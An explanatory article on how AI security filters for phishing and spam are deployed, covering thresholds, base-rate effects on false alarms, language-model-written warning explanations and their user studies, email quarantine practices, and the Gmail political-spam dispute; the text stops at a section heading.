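# How AI security filters are deployed, and what each design does to human oversight and user choice

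## From a detector's verdict to a person: the choices in deploying a filter

An AI security filter is an automated system that judges whether something is dangerous and triggers an action. It can check an email, a file, a question typed to a chatbot or a command that an AI agent is about to run. Email providers use filters against phishing messages, which imitate a trusted sender to steal passwords or money. Companies use them to spot intruders on their networks, and AI developers place them around their models to catch inputs such as requests for help with a cyberattack. Some newer filters look for prompt injection, which is text hidden in content an AI model reads and written to make the model act against its user's wishes.

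The same detector can affect people in very different ways. Suppose a mail provider's filter flags a message as suspicious. The provider could put a warning above the message, silently delete it, alert a specialist, or only log it. The detector's error rate is the same in all four cases, but who can notice a mistake and who can correct it depend on the deployer, the organisation that installs and configures the filter.

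### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most filters built on machine learning start with a number. The software takes features of the item, such as the age of a linked website or the wording of a request, and computes a score for how likely the item is to be dangerous. It then compares the score with a threshold, the score above which the filter acts. An item over the threshold gets a flag, which is the filter's verdict that the item is suspicious, before anyone or anything has acted on it. (Filters that look for the fingerprints of known attacks work more like a yes-or-no match, but they produce flags all the same.)

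A false positive is a harmless item that the filter flags, and a false negative is a dangerous item that it misses. Raising the threshold for flagging an item gives fewer false positives but more false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse, so the deployer has to decide which error is worse. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a study of attackers who misuse a computer's own built-in tools, favors accepting more false positives, on the grounds that it is better for human analysts to sift through extra alerts than to miss a real attack. That advice depends on analysts reviewing the alerts. If a deployer keeps the same low threshold but lets the filter delete whatever it flags, no one checks for false positives before the items are deleted.

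A filter that applies a cut-off may have no way to detect its own failures without feedback from users, as Edwards, Poole and Stoll pointed out about spam filters in *Security Automation Considered Harmful?* (2007). Users can only give feedback on what they can see.

### Five choices after the flag

The deployer first has to decide what happens to a flagged item. A mail system can deliver it, quarantine it, strip out an attachment or delete it. AI services can also use fallback, which means answering a flagged request with a less capable model instead of refusing it. It matters a good deal whether the action can be reversed. Edwards and colleagues expected many people to switch off a spam filter that permanently deletes messages the first time it lost them something important, which assumes that they learn of the loss.

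Deployers choose separately who learns that a filter has acted. Notice means telling the affected person that the filter acted, with or without the reason. An email affects at least two people, and a provider may well tell the recipient about a quarantined message while the sender still believes it arrived. A company's security staff may hear about a flag that neither the sender nor the recipient ever sees.

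A deployer also chooses how specific a reason to give with a warning. "This message looks suspicious" leaves the reader with little to check, while "The link goes to a website that someone registered two days ago" gives them something to compare with what they know about the sender. But an attacker can learn from a precise reason what to change before the next attempt, so a deployer can have an honest motive for staying vague.

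A deployment may also offer recourse, which is any way for a person to get a decision reviewed and reversed, such as a release button in the quarantine folder, an appeal form, or a call to the IT department. Recourse is of little use without notice, because people don't appeal decisions they don't know about. It also has to be fast enough, since releasing an invitation a week after the meeting only corrects the record.

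The last choice is what to log. A useful log entry holds the item or a description of it, the score, the action and anything a person did afterwards. Staff can use such data to check whether alerts were valid and to investigate incidents, according to NIST's *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007), a bulletin from the US standards agency. The deployer needs a log to count the filter's errors, but a very detailed one accumulates other people's private messages.

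The people affected by these choices usually have no part in making them. Edwards and colleagues describe an inherent difference in power between those who set an automated security policy and those who are subject to it, and they argue that problems arise when the two groups hold different values. In one of their examples, a Canadian telecommunications company deliberately blocked its subscribers from reaching the website of the telecommunications workers' union.

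### Four basic designs

Most deployments are built from four designs.

A filter can interrupt users with a warning that shows the flag and leaves the decision to them. Greco, Desolda and Esposito (2023), in *Explaining Phishing Attacks*, argue for this design because even the best detectors will misclassify some mail, and blocking or deleting important messages makes people less productive. They concede that many users have neither the time nor the expertise to judge a malicious message alone.

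Silent blocking means stopping or weakening something without telling the person affected. Weakening counts because a chatbot that quietly gives a worse answer has also withheld something. Silent blocking doesn't require the user's attention, and it gives an attacker less to learn from.

Some deployers instead send the flag to an analyst, typically in a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's systems and handles security alerts. Analysts first triage the alerts, sorting them into those to investigate and those to close. Depending on the set-up, the system either holds the flagged item until they decide or lets it through in the meantime.

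In record-only mode, the filter logs its verdicts and blocks nothing. Deployers can use this mode to test a new filter and count its false positives before letting it block anything.

Real systems mix these designs. Intrusion detection products usually let administrators turn prevention on or off for each type of alert, as NIST explains, so one installation may block one kind of attack and only log another. A mail provider can use several thresholds, deleting the messages with the highest scores and putting a banner on the doubtful ones. A single flag can also combine two designs, blocking a message without telling the recipient while alerting an analyst.

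### Oversight and agency

Keeping a human in the loop involves two people who need different things, though people tend to use the phrase as though any human would do.

Human oversight is the ability of a responsible person to see, judge and change what the filter does. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2025) similarly describes it as at least one human operator monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions for such a person to reduce risk. The overseer needs causal power (an action that makes a difference), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation to choose that action), self-control (including the capacity to stay attentive) and fitting intentions. An analyst who can read every alert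 but cannot release a blocked message lacks causal power, and on this account is only an observer. The EU's AI Act requires comparable abilities for the systems it classes as high-risk, which do not include every security filter. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* includes the ability to override the system's output and to stop the system.

User agency is the affected person's ability to know of a decision, act on it and contest it. The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI place agency and oversight under one heading, *Human Agency and Oversight*, but define agency separately. Under that definition, users should be able to make their own informed decisions and have the knowledge and tools to do so.

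A filter's design can support human oversight while harming user agency, or the reverse. If two analysts at a company review every blocked email within an hour and can release any of them, but employees never hear that the filter exists, oversight is good and employees have almost no agency. The analysts may also release the wrong messages because they don't know which invoice the accounts department was expecting. If instead each user can click past a warning and the provider gets no report, the decision is entirely the user's. But when thousands of people dismiss the same mistaken warning, nobody responsible can see this and adjust the threshold.

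### One million messages

How much these choices matter depends on how often the filter is wrong, which is hard to judge by intuition. Suppose a filter catches 99% of malicious messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It receives a million messages, and the base rate, the share that are actually malicious, is 0.1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
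| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,980 | 989,020 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,980 flags, 990 are correct, or about 9%. Harmless messages outnumber malicious ones by 999 to 1, so flagging 1% of the harmless messages produces far more flags than catching nearly all of the malicious ones.

Judging a filter by its 1% false alarm rate while ignoring that only 0.1% of messages are malicious is an example of the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), illustrates the fallacy with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson concluded that in computer security, the false alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness far more than the detection rate does. The same is true of this filter. If it caught every malicious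 message, the share of correct flags would rise only from 9.0% to 9.1%. If it wrongly flagged one harmless message in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, about half of its flags would be correct.

Overall accuracy hides all this. The filter classifies 99% of the million messages correctly, but a filter that never flagged anything would score 99.9%. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, rejects accuracy as a measure for security tools because the harmless items a tool correctly leaves alone are so numerous that they outweigh everything else in the score.

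The 9% figure may be too high. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

The deployer must therefore decide what happens to the 9,990 messages flagged in error. If the filter warns users, each error interrupts someone, and there are roughly ten false warnings for every correct one. Some recipients will recognise the sender and carry on, losing a few seconds. Others will heed the warning and leave a genuine message unopened. This design does at least show each error to someone who may recognise it.

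If the filter blocks silently, its errors become 9,990 lost messages, perhaps including a job offer or a reply from a hospital. The sender thinks the recipient is ignoring them, and the recipient doesn't know the message exists. Few people complain, so the deployer can't easily tell this filter from one that makes few errors.

If analysts review the flags at three minutes each, all 10,980 take 549 hours, and about 500 of those hours go on harmless messages. If the million messages are one day's mail, the centre would need 69 people working eight-hour shifts on nothing else. Three minutes is also fairly quick. Erbacher uses a rate of 12 alerts an hour, which would bring the total to 915 hours.

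In record-only mode, the errors become 9,990 log lines, which may well go unread. They harm nobody, but all 1,000 malicious messages still reach their targets because the filter blocks nothing. The log does make it easy to estimate how often the filter's flags are wrong. Checking a random 200 of them would take about ten hours, and a reviewer would expect to find around 18 that were right.

These sums leave out the fact that people pay less attention to the last flag than to the first. Losing attention after seeing the same prompt repeatedly is called habituation; Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, give "warning fatigue" as another name for it. According to *When information security depends on font size* (2022), habituation can spread to a warning a person has never seen if it resembles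 familiar ones.

People can get used to warnings and stop responding to them, even when the warnings are correct. Frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore warnings more deliberately. Axelsson expected that if few alarms were true, a security officer would soon learn to ignore them all. Overloaded analysts also take shortcuts, which Ndichu and colleagues list as suppressing whole classes of alert with blanket rules, skimming by severity, and relying too heavily on the severity score the tool assigns.

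That last shortcut is close to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's verdict without checking it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the bias to include discounting information that contradicts the machine. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of mistakes that result. People make errors of commission when they act on a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission when they overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

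Recipients may take delivery as a sign that a message is safe, which could lead to errors of omission with the ten malicious messages that the filter missed. The analyst risks errors of commission, such as blocking a harmless message because the filter flagged it. The EDPS regards a decision as equivalent to an automated one if the operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it. In the example, an analyst who confirmed every flag would work for 549 hours and block the same 9,990 harmless messages as the silent filter.

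## Phishing warnings that explain themselves to the user

A phishing warning formally leaves the final decision to the user, usually with a large button to go back and a smaller link to continue. But a user who obeys every warning adds as little to the filter as an analyst who confirms every flag, so the choice is only useful if the user can tell a correct warning from a mistaken one.

Users also tend to get the difficult cases. *How Johnny Experiences Phishing Warnings* (Pham, 2025) presents warnings as a supplement to automatic detection, for edge cases that the detector can't settle. It isn't clear that users can do better, since even security experts struggle to judge a link without tools and extra information, as *I Don't Need an Expert! Making URL Phishing Features Human Comprehensible* (Althobaiti, Meng and Vaniea, 2021) points out. An explanation inside the warning could supply some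 of that information, and language models can now write one for each message.

### Banners, interruptions and click-through rates

A passive warning, such as the strip of text Gmail puts above a suspicious email, lets the reader carry on without responding. An active warning interrupts the reader by blocking the link or page until they choose what to do. In *Can Large Language Models Automate Phishing Warning Explanations?*, Cau, Desolda and colleagues (2025) call passive warnings largely ineffective and cite several experiments in which interruptions worked better. One of these, *Put Your Warning Where Your Link Is* (2019), tested warnings placed close to the suspicious link and warnings that appear when the reader hovers over it.

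*Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a long-term study that sent employees simulated phishing emails, found that employees clicked far less often when suspicious emails had a warning at the top, and fewer went on to do what the attacker wanted. Detailed warnings protected employees no better than short ones.

The best-known field study of browser warnings, Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013), measured how people responded to more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's. They also continued past 70% of Chrome's warnings about a problem with a website's encryption. Most people therefore turned back when the warning was about phishing or malware, although Saha Roy, Torres and Nilizadeh's *Explain, Don't Just Warn!* (2025) cites the study as showing that users often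 ignore warnings. A high click-through rate isn't always bad, because encryption warnings often appear on harmless sites whose owners have made a configuration mistake, and users who continue may be judging correctly.

Chrome, Firefox and Safari all use Google Safe Browsing, which Saha Roy and colleagues describe as relying mainly on a list of known bad addresses and showing the same generic warning for each. In 2025, Google began using Gemini Nano, a small language model that runs on the user's device, in desktop Chrome's Enhanced Protection mode to look for signs of fake tech-support pages. Safe Browsing uses the model's output to decide whether to show a full-page warning. On some Android phones, if the owner turns the feature on, an on-device model analyses phone calls and alerts the owner when a conversation resembles a scam. The owner then decides whether to hang up. Because the analysis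 happens on the phone, the conversation stays private, but Google doesn't learn of a false alarm unless the owner reports it.

### An experiment with 750 people

Cau and colleagues tested whether language models could write warning explanations as well as experts. They recruited 600 people online, told them they were trying out a new email client, and had them work through an inbox of 14 emails as a fictional employee. Two of the emails were phishing, and anyone who clicked the link in one got an active warning with an explanation. The researchers also had the system warn about one genuine email to see how people would respond to a false alarm.

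Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, both since surpassed by newer models, wrote the explanations. Each participant saw only one model's text, in one of two styles. A feature-based explanation identifies something suspicious in the email. For a fake Instagram message, Claude wrote that the link showed a string of numbers instead of "instagram.com" and called this "a deceptive trick to send you to a fake website." A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to change for the filter to let the email through. For the same message, Claude wrote that it "would have been safe if the link used Instagram's actual website name" and gave an example of a genuine address.

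For comparison, the researchers reused data on 150 people from an earlier study with the same procedure, in which experts had written feature-based explanations by hand. This made five groups of 150, but participants were randomly assigned only among the four new ones. The researchers left out a group with no explanation because the earlier study had already compared generic and explained warnings. It found click-through rates on phishing of 20.8% with a generic warning and 11.8% with an explained one.

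The main measure was the click-through rate, the share of displayed warnings that people clicked past. It was 9.94% with the manual explanations, 9.39% with Claude's feature-based ones and 14.56% with Llama's. On the two real phishing emails alone, the rate was 7.48% with Claude's feature-based explanations, 10.27% with its counterfactual ones and 14.62% with Llama's feature-based ones.

Hardly any of these differences are statistically significant. Claude's explanations and the manual ones did not differ significantly, which Cau and colleagues take to show that a model can replace the experts. But failing to find a difference between groups of 150 doesn't show that there is none. The three feature-based groups came closest to differing significantly on real phishing. The researchers report a p-value (the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the wording had no effect) of 0.05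 for that comparison and treat it as significant, but their test statistic, 5.86 with two degrees of freedom, gives 0.053, just over the usual cut-off. The direct comparison of Claude with Llama had a p-value of 0.084. Participants found Llama's explanations significantly easier to understand than the manual ones, but that didn't make them click less.

The comparison of the two styles pools both models and leaves out the manual group.

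| Click-through rate | Feature-based | Counterfactual | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All warnings | 11.97% | 11.41% | 0.827 |
| Real phishing | 11.03% | 12.04% | 0.724 |
| False alarm | 14.06% | 10.00% | 0.288 |

The results don't support the claims in the paper's abstract that feature-based explanations were more effective against genuine phishing and that counterfactual ones "diminished false-positive rates". The difference on real phishing is one percentage point and could easily be chance. On the false alarm, a lower click-through rate is worse because it means more people obeyed a mistaken warning, and Cau and colleagues state in their methods that a higher rate is preferable there. If the four-point gap were real, it would count against counterfactual explanations. Nor could the wording of an explanation change the filter's false positive rate, since the filter has already flagged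 the email by the time anyone reads it.

The table also allows a rough test of whether the explanations informed participants. If they did, participants should have clicked past the false alarm much more often than past the warnings about real phishing. With feature-based explanations they did so only three percentage points more often, and with counterfactual explanations they did so less often. Participants heeded between 86% and 90% of the warnings, whether or not the filter was right. The set-up may partly explain this, because there was only one false alarm and someone playing a fictional employee loses nothing by ignoring a Facebook message.

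But the explanations gave people little chance to do better. The genuine email had a link labelled "protect your account" that led to facebook.com. Claude's feature-based explanation described this as a trick attackers use to make readers think they are going to Facebook when they are not. Llama's called the real Facebook address an imitation, but it included the address, so a careful reader could have caught the mistake.

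When choosing models, the researchers had dropped Llama 3.2 90B, along with Gemini 1.5 Pro, because they couldn't get it to explain why the genuine email was dangerous. That is understandable in an experiment that needs an explanation for every warning. In a deployed filter, though, a model's failure to give a reason may be a useful sign that the flag is wrong, and a deployer who picks a model that always gives one loses that sign.

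### When the advice is wrong

Saka, Vakali and colleagues (2025), in *Judging Phishing under Uncertainty*, asked 489 people to judge emails with and without guidance. One group got generic tips, another got accurate advice based on features of the specific email, and a third got "realistic" advice. Their project page, *Phishing User Guidance* (2024), describes this as the same kind of tailored advice with occasional errors of the sort an AI system might make. Advice about the specific email helped more than generic tips, but errors in it could mislead people and lower their accuracy. So participants did not reliably notice the errors, even though they could see the email.

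*Can You Walk Me Through It?* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) presents SmishX, a system that uses GPT-4o to investigate text messages roughly as a human analyst would. It extracts any links and brand names, follows each link through its redirections to the final page, looks up the history of the web address and takes a screenshot of the site. It also searches for the brand's official website to see whether the addresses match. The model then assesses this evidence, writes a detailed report and condenses it into a short explanation that starts with a verdict and ends with advice. SmishX correctly classified 98.8% of 1,200 real messages.

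In the first of two user studies, 125 people judged ten messages, read SmishX's explanation of each and judged again. Their average accuracy rose from 71.2% to 92.8%. The largest gain was on legitimate messages, from 59.4% to 88.5%, because people had started out too suspicious. But SmishX was right about all ten messages, so anyone who simply copied its verdicts would have scored 100%. All of the remaining errors came from the 7.2% of final judgements in which participants disagreed with SmishX. The result therefore doesn't show whether people followed the reasoning or just adopted the answer. The study had no group that saw the verdict without the explanation, which would have helped to separate the two.

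The second study, with 50 new participants, added one phishing message that SmishX wrongly labeled legitimate. Before reading the explanation, 24 participants correctly identified the message as phishing. After reading it, 18 of them changed their answer to "legitimate". Of the six who didn't, two mentioned odd wording and two distrusted the shortened link, both visible in the message itself.

This was a single message, and Wang and colleagues needed several rounds of experiments to write one that fooled their system. Still, people had little reason to stay alert after ten correct verdicts, and a more accurate detector gives them even less reason. Users could check a verdict by clicking a button to open SmishX's detailed report, but in the first study 97 of the 125 participants never opened it, although 68% wanted it to stay available.

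Similar mistakes happen outside experiments. Consumer NZ's *Google's AI told me a scam email was legit* describes how the AI summary above Google's search results presented a scam email received by the writer's partner as legitimate. Google replied that the vast majority of these summaries are helpful and factual, and that it uses cases like this to improve its systems.

Wang and colleagues suggest phrasing the two verdicts differently. If the system detects phishing, it can state its decision and the evidence. If a message seems legitimate, it would report only that it had not found enough evidence to decide, and advise the person to go to the company's official website instead of using the link. The advice would have to stay easy to follow, and users would probably pay less attention to it if the same caution appeared on every delivery notice.

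### Explanations that teach

PhishXplain, a browser extension by Saha Roy and colleagues, replaces the browser's generic phishing warning with a detailed one. The browser's own filter still decides which pages to flag, and the extension acts only after that. It first captures the page's address and code, and labels the parts that visitors can see, such as links, buttons and forms. A small language model running on the user's computer, Llama 3.2 3B, then compares these parts with a table of 26 common phishing features, which two researchers compiled by reviewing 1,000 phishing sites.

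The model selects up to four matching features. A second prompt then has it fill the gaps in a ready-made sentence about each one, for example by inserting the page's misspelled words into a sentence about typos. Fixed sentences leave a small model less room to invent things. The software then draws boxes around the suspicious parts of a screenshot of the site. The process takes about five seconds, and no browsing data leaves the machine.

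In a month-long test in early 2025, the researchers' browser visited 8,752 phishing sites. Safe Browsing flagged 7,091 of them, and PhishXplain produced an explanation for 6,659 of those, or 94%. The 96% accuracy figure comes from a manual check of 500 of the sites, in which 1,316 of 1,368 listed clues were correct. The test included no harmless sites flagged by mistake, so it does not show whether PhishXplain would produce false reasons for a false alarm, as the models in the experiment by Cau and colleagues did.

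The other 1,661 sites triggered no warning for PhishXplain to explain. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) studied real phishing sites like these that commercial detectors had missed. Visitors to such sites have only their own judgement to protect them, and PhishXplain can help only if they learned something from an earlier explanation.

Saha Roy and colleagues tested this with 150 people. Everyone saw four phishing sites. Half the people saw them with PhishXplain's warnings and half with generic ones. Everyone then judged eight other sites with no warnings. Those who had seen explanations recognised 87% of the phishing sites on average, against 60% in the other group. They also scored higher on the harmless sites, 74% against 65%, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.055). The people who knew least about security gained most, averaging 6.8 out of eight with explanations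 and 5.0 without, while experts did about equally well either way.

This is better evidence of informed judgement than the SmishX result, because participants had no verdict to copy. But the conditions were favourable. The researchers chose test sites with the same kinds of features described in the explanations, and participants judged the sites within minutes of reading those explanations. Participants also had to engage with the warnings, because they were required to write down why each of the first four sites was phishing. Few people do that at work, which may be one reason detailed warnings did no better than short ones in *Phishing in Organizations*.

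### Informing people or getting them to comply

A warning that gives a specific reason, such as the two-day-old website in the earlier example, supports user agency because people can correctly reach different decisions from the same fact. A customer of a long-established bank can conclude that something is wrong, while someone whose friend has just opened a shop may recognise the site as the friend's.

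Much warning design aims to make users comply. When Cau and colleagues asked participants what the warning was meant to get them to do, 71% to 78% of each group answered that they should not continue. The researchers recommend telling language models to spell out severe consequences, such as data theft, "to drive compliant behavior". That may well prevent some fraud. But describing what a thief could do with a stolen password doesn't help the user judge whether this email comes from a thief, and it is just as frightening when the filter is wrong.

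People in the Claude groups who avoided a phishing link often mentioned details from the explanation, such as a mismatched address, and the researchers conclude that the content influenced the decision. It may have, but people can repeat a reason without checking it. The 18 people who gave up a correct answer after reading SmishX's explanation had also been given a detailed reason.

Simply obeying a filter's warnings is reasonable if the filter is right far more often than its users, and many people would rather not investigate their email. A deployer who takes this view has in effect chosen blocking with an override, and should measure false alarms and offer recourse as for any other block. Wang and colleagues suggest that the system block messages it classifies with high confidence and show users the uncertain ones with an explanation. They add that users need a sense of control over their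 messages to trust the system. Their proposal takes less of users' attention, but it leaves the hardest cases to users, who are the least equipped to judge them.

More options would help users who can't tell whether an email is real. According to a University of Edinburgh project page on phishing advice, users can currently delete the message, which is frightening if it might be genuine, or report it and wait for advice, which is slow. A warning could also offer to open the company's official website, or suggest calling the sender on a number the user already has. Either option would let users reach their account or colleague without first working out whether the email is real.

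### Repeated warnings

The experiments with explained warnings each lasted a single session, so they show how people respond while an explanation is new. Cau and colleagues found a hint of what happens later. Each extra point participants gave a warning for familiarity, on a five-point scale, was associated with about 2.2 times the odds of clicking past it, which the researchers interpret as habituation. However, participants gave these ratings after the task, and the researchers did not vary how many warnings participants had seen before, so familiarity may not have caused the clicks.

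One remedy for habituation is a polymorphic warning, which changes its appearance or content each time it appears. Cau and colleagues cite 2015 experimental work by Anderson and others in which users habituated significantly less to such warnings than to static ones, and they note that browsers and email clients still don't use them. Writing an explanation for each message changes the text automatically. Changing the text but keeping the same red box probably isn't enough, because habituation can carry over between warnings that look alike. PhishXplain's ready-made sentences would also become familiar over time.

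Changing how warnings look can regain users' attention, but it doesn't make the warnings more accurate. In the experiment by Cau and colleagues, two of the three possible warnings were correct, compared with about one in eleven in the earlier example of a million messages. When most warnings are wrong, users who have learned to click past them are usually right to do so, and a redesign that made them obey would mainly cause them to miss genuine messages.

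## Email filtering that recipients rarely see

Mail providers stop a great deal of mail before it reaches the recipient, who may see neither the message nor any sign that it existed. By contrast, a user who clicks past a phishing warning at least knows there was a message.

### What can happen to one invoice

When a small supplier emails a customer an invoice with a payment link, the customer's email provider can refuse the message at its server, hold it in quarantine, put it in the spam folder or deliver it to the inbox.

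Gmail rejects some mail that fails authentication, which checks whether a message really comes from the domain in its address. Two of these checks are SPF, which uses a published list of the servers allowed to send mail for a domain, and DKIM, which uses a cryptographic signature on each message. Google's *Email sender guidelines* require every sender to set up at least one of them, and say that Gmail may send unauthenticated mail to spam or reject it with error 5.7.26. In November 2025, Google began enforcing its sender rules more strictly, with temporary and permanent rejections, according to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

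The supplier learns more from a rejection than from any other outcome, because its mail server receives the error and it can then fix its settings and resend the invoice. The customer sees nothing, and an administrator has no stored copy to release. Google can safely give a precise reason for the rejection, because an impostor who doesn't control the supplier's domain can't use the information to pass the check.

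In quarantine, the provider accepts the message but holds it outside the mailbox, so to the sender it looks like a normal delivery. In Microsoft 365, the filter's verdict determines who can release the message. By default, recipients can view, release or delete messages quarantined as bulk mail, spam or ordinary phishing. Malware and "high confidence phishing" fall under a stricter default, which Microsoft's *Quarantined messages FAQ* calls AdminOnlyAccessPolicy, and recipients can do nothing with those messages. An administrator can choose a looser policy, but if that policy normally lets recipients release their own mail, it only lets them request the release of these two kinds. Administrators can view, release and delete everything in quarantine.

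The strict default makes sense because someone who believes a fake invoice would release it. But if the invoice is genuine, the customer's accounts department may be the only people who know that, and they can't see it. According to Microsoft, some organisations let only their security team sort quarantined mail, while others let employees do part of the work to help a small team.

Administrators use a separate setting to choose whether recipients are notified about their quarantined mail and whether notifications come every four hours, daily or weekly, according to Microsoft. With weekly notifications, the customer could learn about the invoice six days late. Administrators can't block employees from the quarantine page, but an employee who gets no notification has to think to check it.

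The spam folder leaves the most control with the recipient, who can open the message and move it to the inbox without asking anyone. The supplier again learns nothing. But people rarely open their spam folders, as Iqbal, Khan and colleagues point out in *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (2022), and a personal Gmail account has no administrator who might look there instead.

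### Why providers block silently, and why they miss their mistakes

Gmail had more than 1.5 billion monthly users when Google (2022) wrote to the US election regulator about its spam filter. If a provider asked users about every doubtful message, they would soon stop reading the questions. Showing people a dangerous message is also risky, because some will click past even a warning that includes an explanation, while withholding the message keeps them from clicking its links.

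Most mistakes also do little harm to the recipient, who might lose a newsletter or a discount code. The occasional lost invoice does far more harm, but recipients rarely complain about either kind of loss.

User reports make this worse. Recipients can click to report phishing that reaches their inbox, but a wanted message in quarantine goes unreported unless someone looks for it. A provider that adjusts its filter based on reports will therefore hear much more about false negatives than false positives, and lowering the quarantine threshold will look like an improvement even when users lose mail they wanted.

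The figures that Google gives senders have the same gap. The spam rate in its Postmaster Tools is the share of a sender's messages that recipients mark as spam. It covers only messages delivered to the inboxes of active users, so it can look misleadingly low if Gmail already filters most of the sender's mail, according to CaptainDNS's *Gmail verifies the sender, not the desire to receive those emails* (2026). If Gmail put 90,000 of a sender's 100,000 messages in spam, and 20 of the other 10,000 recipients complained, the sender would see a spam rate of 0.2%.

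To measure false positives properly, someone would have to check a random sample of blocked mail. The provider's staff would have to read private messages, and they still might not know whether the recipient wanted each one. Outsiders can't draw such a sample, but they can open test accounts and see where messages go, or wait for a mistake large enough that people notice.

### A week of wrongly quarantined mail

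In February 2026, an updated Microsoft rule for spotting suspicious links mistakenly quarantined legitimate mail in Exchange Online, the company's email service for organisations. The incident lasted about seven and a half days, from 5 to 12 February, according to Microsoft's incident notice, *EX1227432* (2026).

The rule wrongly flagged thousands of legitimate web addresses, according to a report on Microsoft's own review, *Anti-phishing rules mistakenly blocked emails, Teams messages* (2026). It also stopped people from opening links in messages, including in the chat program Teams. The blocked links probably made the fault easier to notice than missing mail alone would have, since people can tell when a link they click is blocked. Microsoft did not disclose how many customers the error affected, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft Investigates Exchange Online Issue Causing False Phishing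 Alerts*.

To reverse the error, engineers reviewed quarantined messages and released the ones they confirmed as legitimate. They could do this only because the filter had kept the messages. If it had rejected them at the server, the senders would have had to resend them but would have known about the problem on the first day.

Microsoft traced this incident to detection rules, but machine learning has caused similar ones. In 2025 one of Microsoft's models flagged mail from Gmail accounts as spam, according to International Business Times UK's *What Is Phishing?*. In 2024 a change to the company's phishing detection misjudged legitimate mail because of when the senders' domains were created, and the disruption lasted more than two weeks. If a warning mentions a domain's age, recipients can weigh that against what they know of the sender, but quarantine doesn't give them that chance.

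### Testing Gmail from outside

Errors that affect some senders more than others are harder to prove. The longest public dispute over such errors is about political fundraising email in the United States, where Republicans accuse Gmail of sending their messages to spam more often than Democrats'.

The Markup (2020) tested how Gmail sorted political email, using a single address. Iqbal and colleagues, computer scientists at North Carolina State University, later opened 102 accounts, split equally among Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and subscribed them to the mailing lists of 236 candidates for president, Senate and House. They collected 318,108 emails between July and November 2020.

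In the accounts that the researchers left untouched, Gmail marked 67.6% of Republican emails as spam and 8.2% of Democratic ones. Outlook marked 95.8% of Democratic emails and 75.4% of Republican ones. Yahoo also marked a higher share of Democratic emails, by 14.2 percentage points.

The two parties might have written different kinds of email. To test this, the researchers used propensity score matching. They used each email's measurable features to estimate how likely it was to come from the party that a provider flagged more often, then paired emails from the two parties with nearly equal estimates. One comparison used features such as length, capital letters, links and images, and six others used words associated with particular topics. In Gmail, the gap stayed above 40 percentage points in every comparison.

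So the wording and layout that Iqbal and colleagues measured don't explain most of the gap. But they didn't match emails on the sender's reputation, including how often other recipients had complained. They could see which server had sent each email but decided not to match on it because both parties mostly used large marketing companies. Campaigns that use the same company can still have very different mailing lists. The researchers suggest that the filters may have learned from voters who marked certain campaign emails as spam.

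They also tested what happens when users correct the filter. In four Gmail accounts they moved everything in the spam folder to the inbox every five days, and in another four they did the opposite.

| Gmail accounts | Democratic emails marked as spam | Republican emails marked as spam |
|---|---|---|
| Left untouched | 8.2% | 67.6% |
| Inbox mail moved to spam | 54.2% | 83.9% |
| Spam moved to inbox | 0% | 5.3% |

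Gmail users can evidently correct most of this filtering if they find it. On Outlook and Yahoo, the filtering barely changed when the researchers moved emails out of spam. Merely reading the emails made little difference on any of the three services.

The untouched accounts therefore show how Gmail treats a new user who never corrects its filtering, and it may treat a typical voter differently. The 67.6% figure is also not a false positive rate. The accounts were subscribed to the emails, but no real person had wanted to read them, and subscribers can disagree about whether the same fundraising appeal is spam.

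Republican politicians cited the study as proof of deliberate bias. Muhammad Shahzad, one of the researchers, disagreed, saying the study offers no evidence that anyone set out to sway an election, MediaPost reports. The paper does call the filters biased, meaning that they treated the parties' emails differently, and it urges providers to audit them. Google denied any bias. After senators questioned the company at a lunch, Republican Senator Ted Cruz complained that it had "refused to provide any data", according to MediaPost's *Google Rejects Claim Gmail Filters Are Biased After Research Emerges*.

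### The lawsuit

In October 2022 the Republican National Committee (RNC) sued Google, alleging that Gmail had diverted its emails to spam for a short period each month from February to September. According to Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC’s Lawsuit Over Gmail’s Spam Filter*, the RNC also alleged that the diversions stopped once it sued, even though it was sending more email than before. Email volume alone would not easily explain that change, but one would also expect the diversions to stop if Google had fixed an ordinary fault.

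No court decided whether the filter was biased. A district judge dismissed the case, calling the RNC's claims "pure speculation", and the Federal Election Commission dismissed a separate Republican complaint. The Ninth Circuit upheld the judge's dismissal on 16 January 2026. Its ruling in *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026) depended on whether the RNC had a valid legal claim, which the judges could decide without settling the question of bias.

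The ruling rests largely on the fact that the RNC wasn't a Gmail user. The judges reasoned that Google filters mail as a service to its users and had no special relationship with an outside sender that would support the RNC's claims. They also worried that a duty of care towards senders could discourage useful spam filtering. This limits recourse, because the RNC, which noticed the missing mail by tracking its own campaigns, had no claim, and the users whom the filter serves had little chance of noticing anything.

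### The WinRed links

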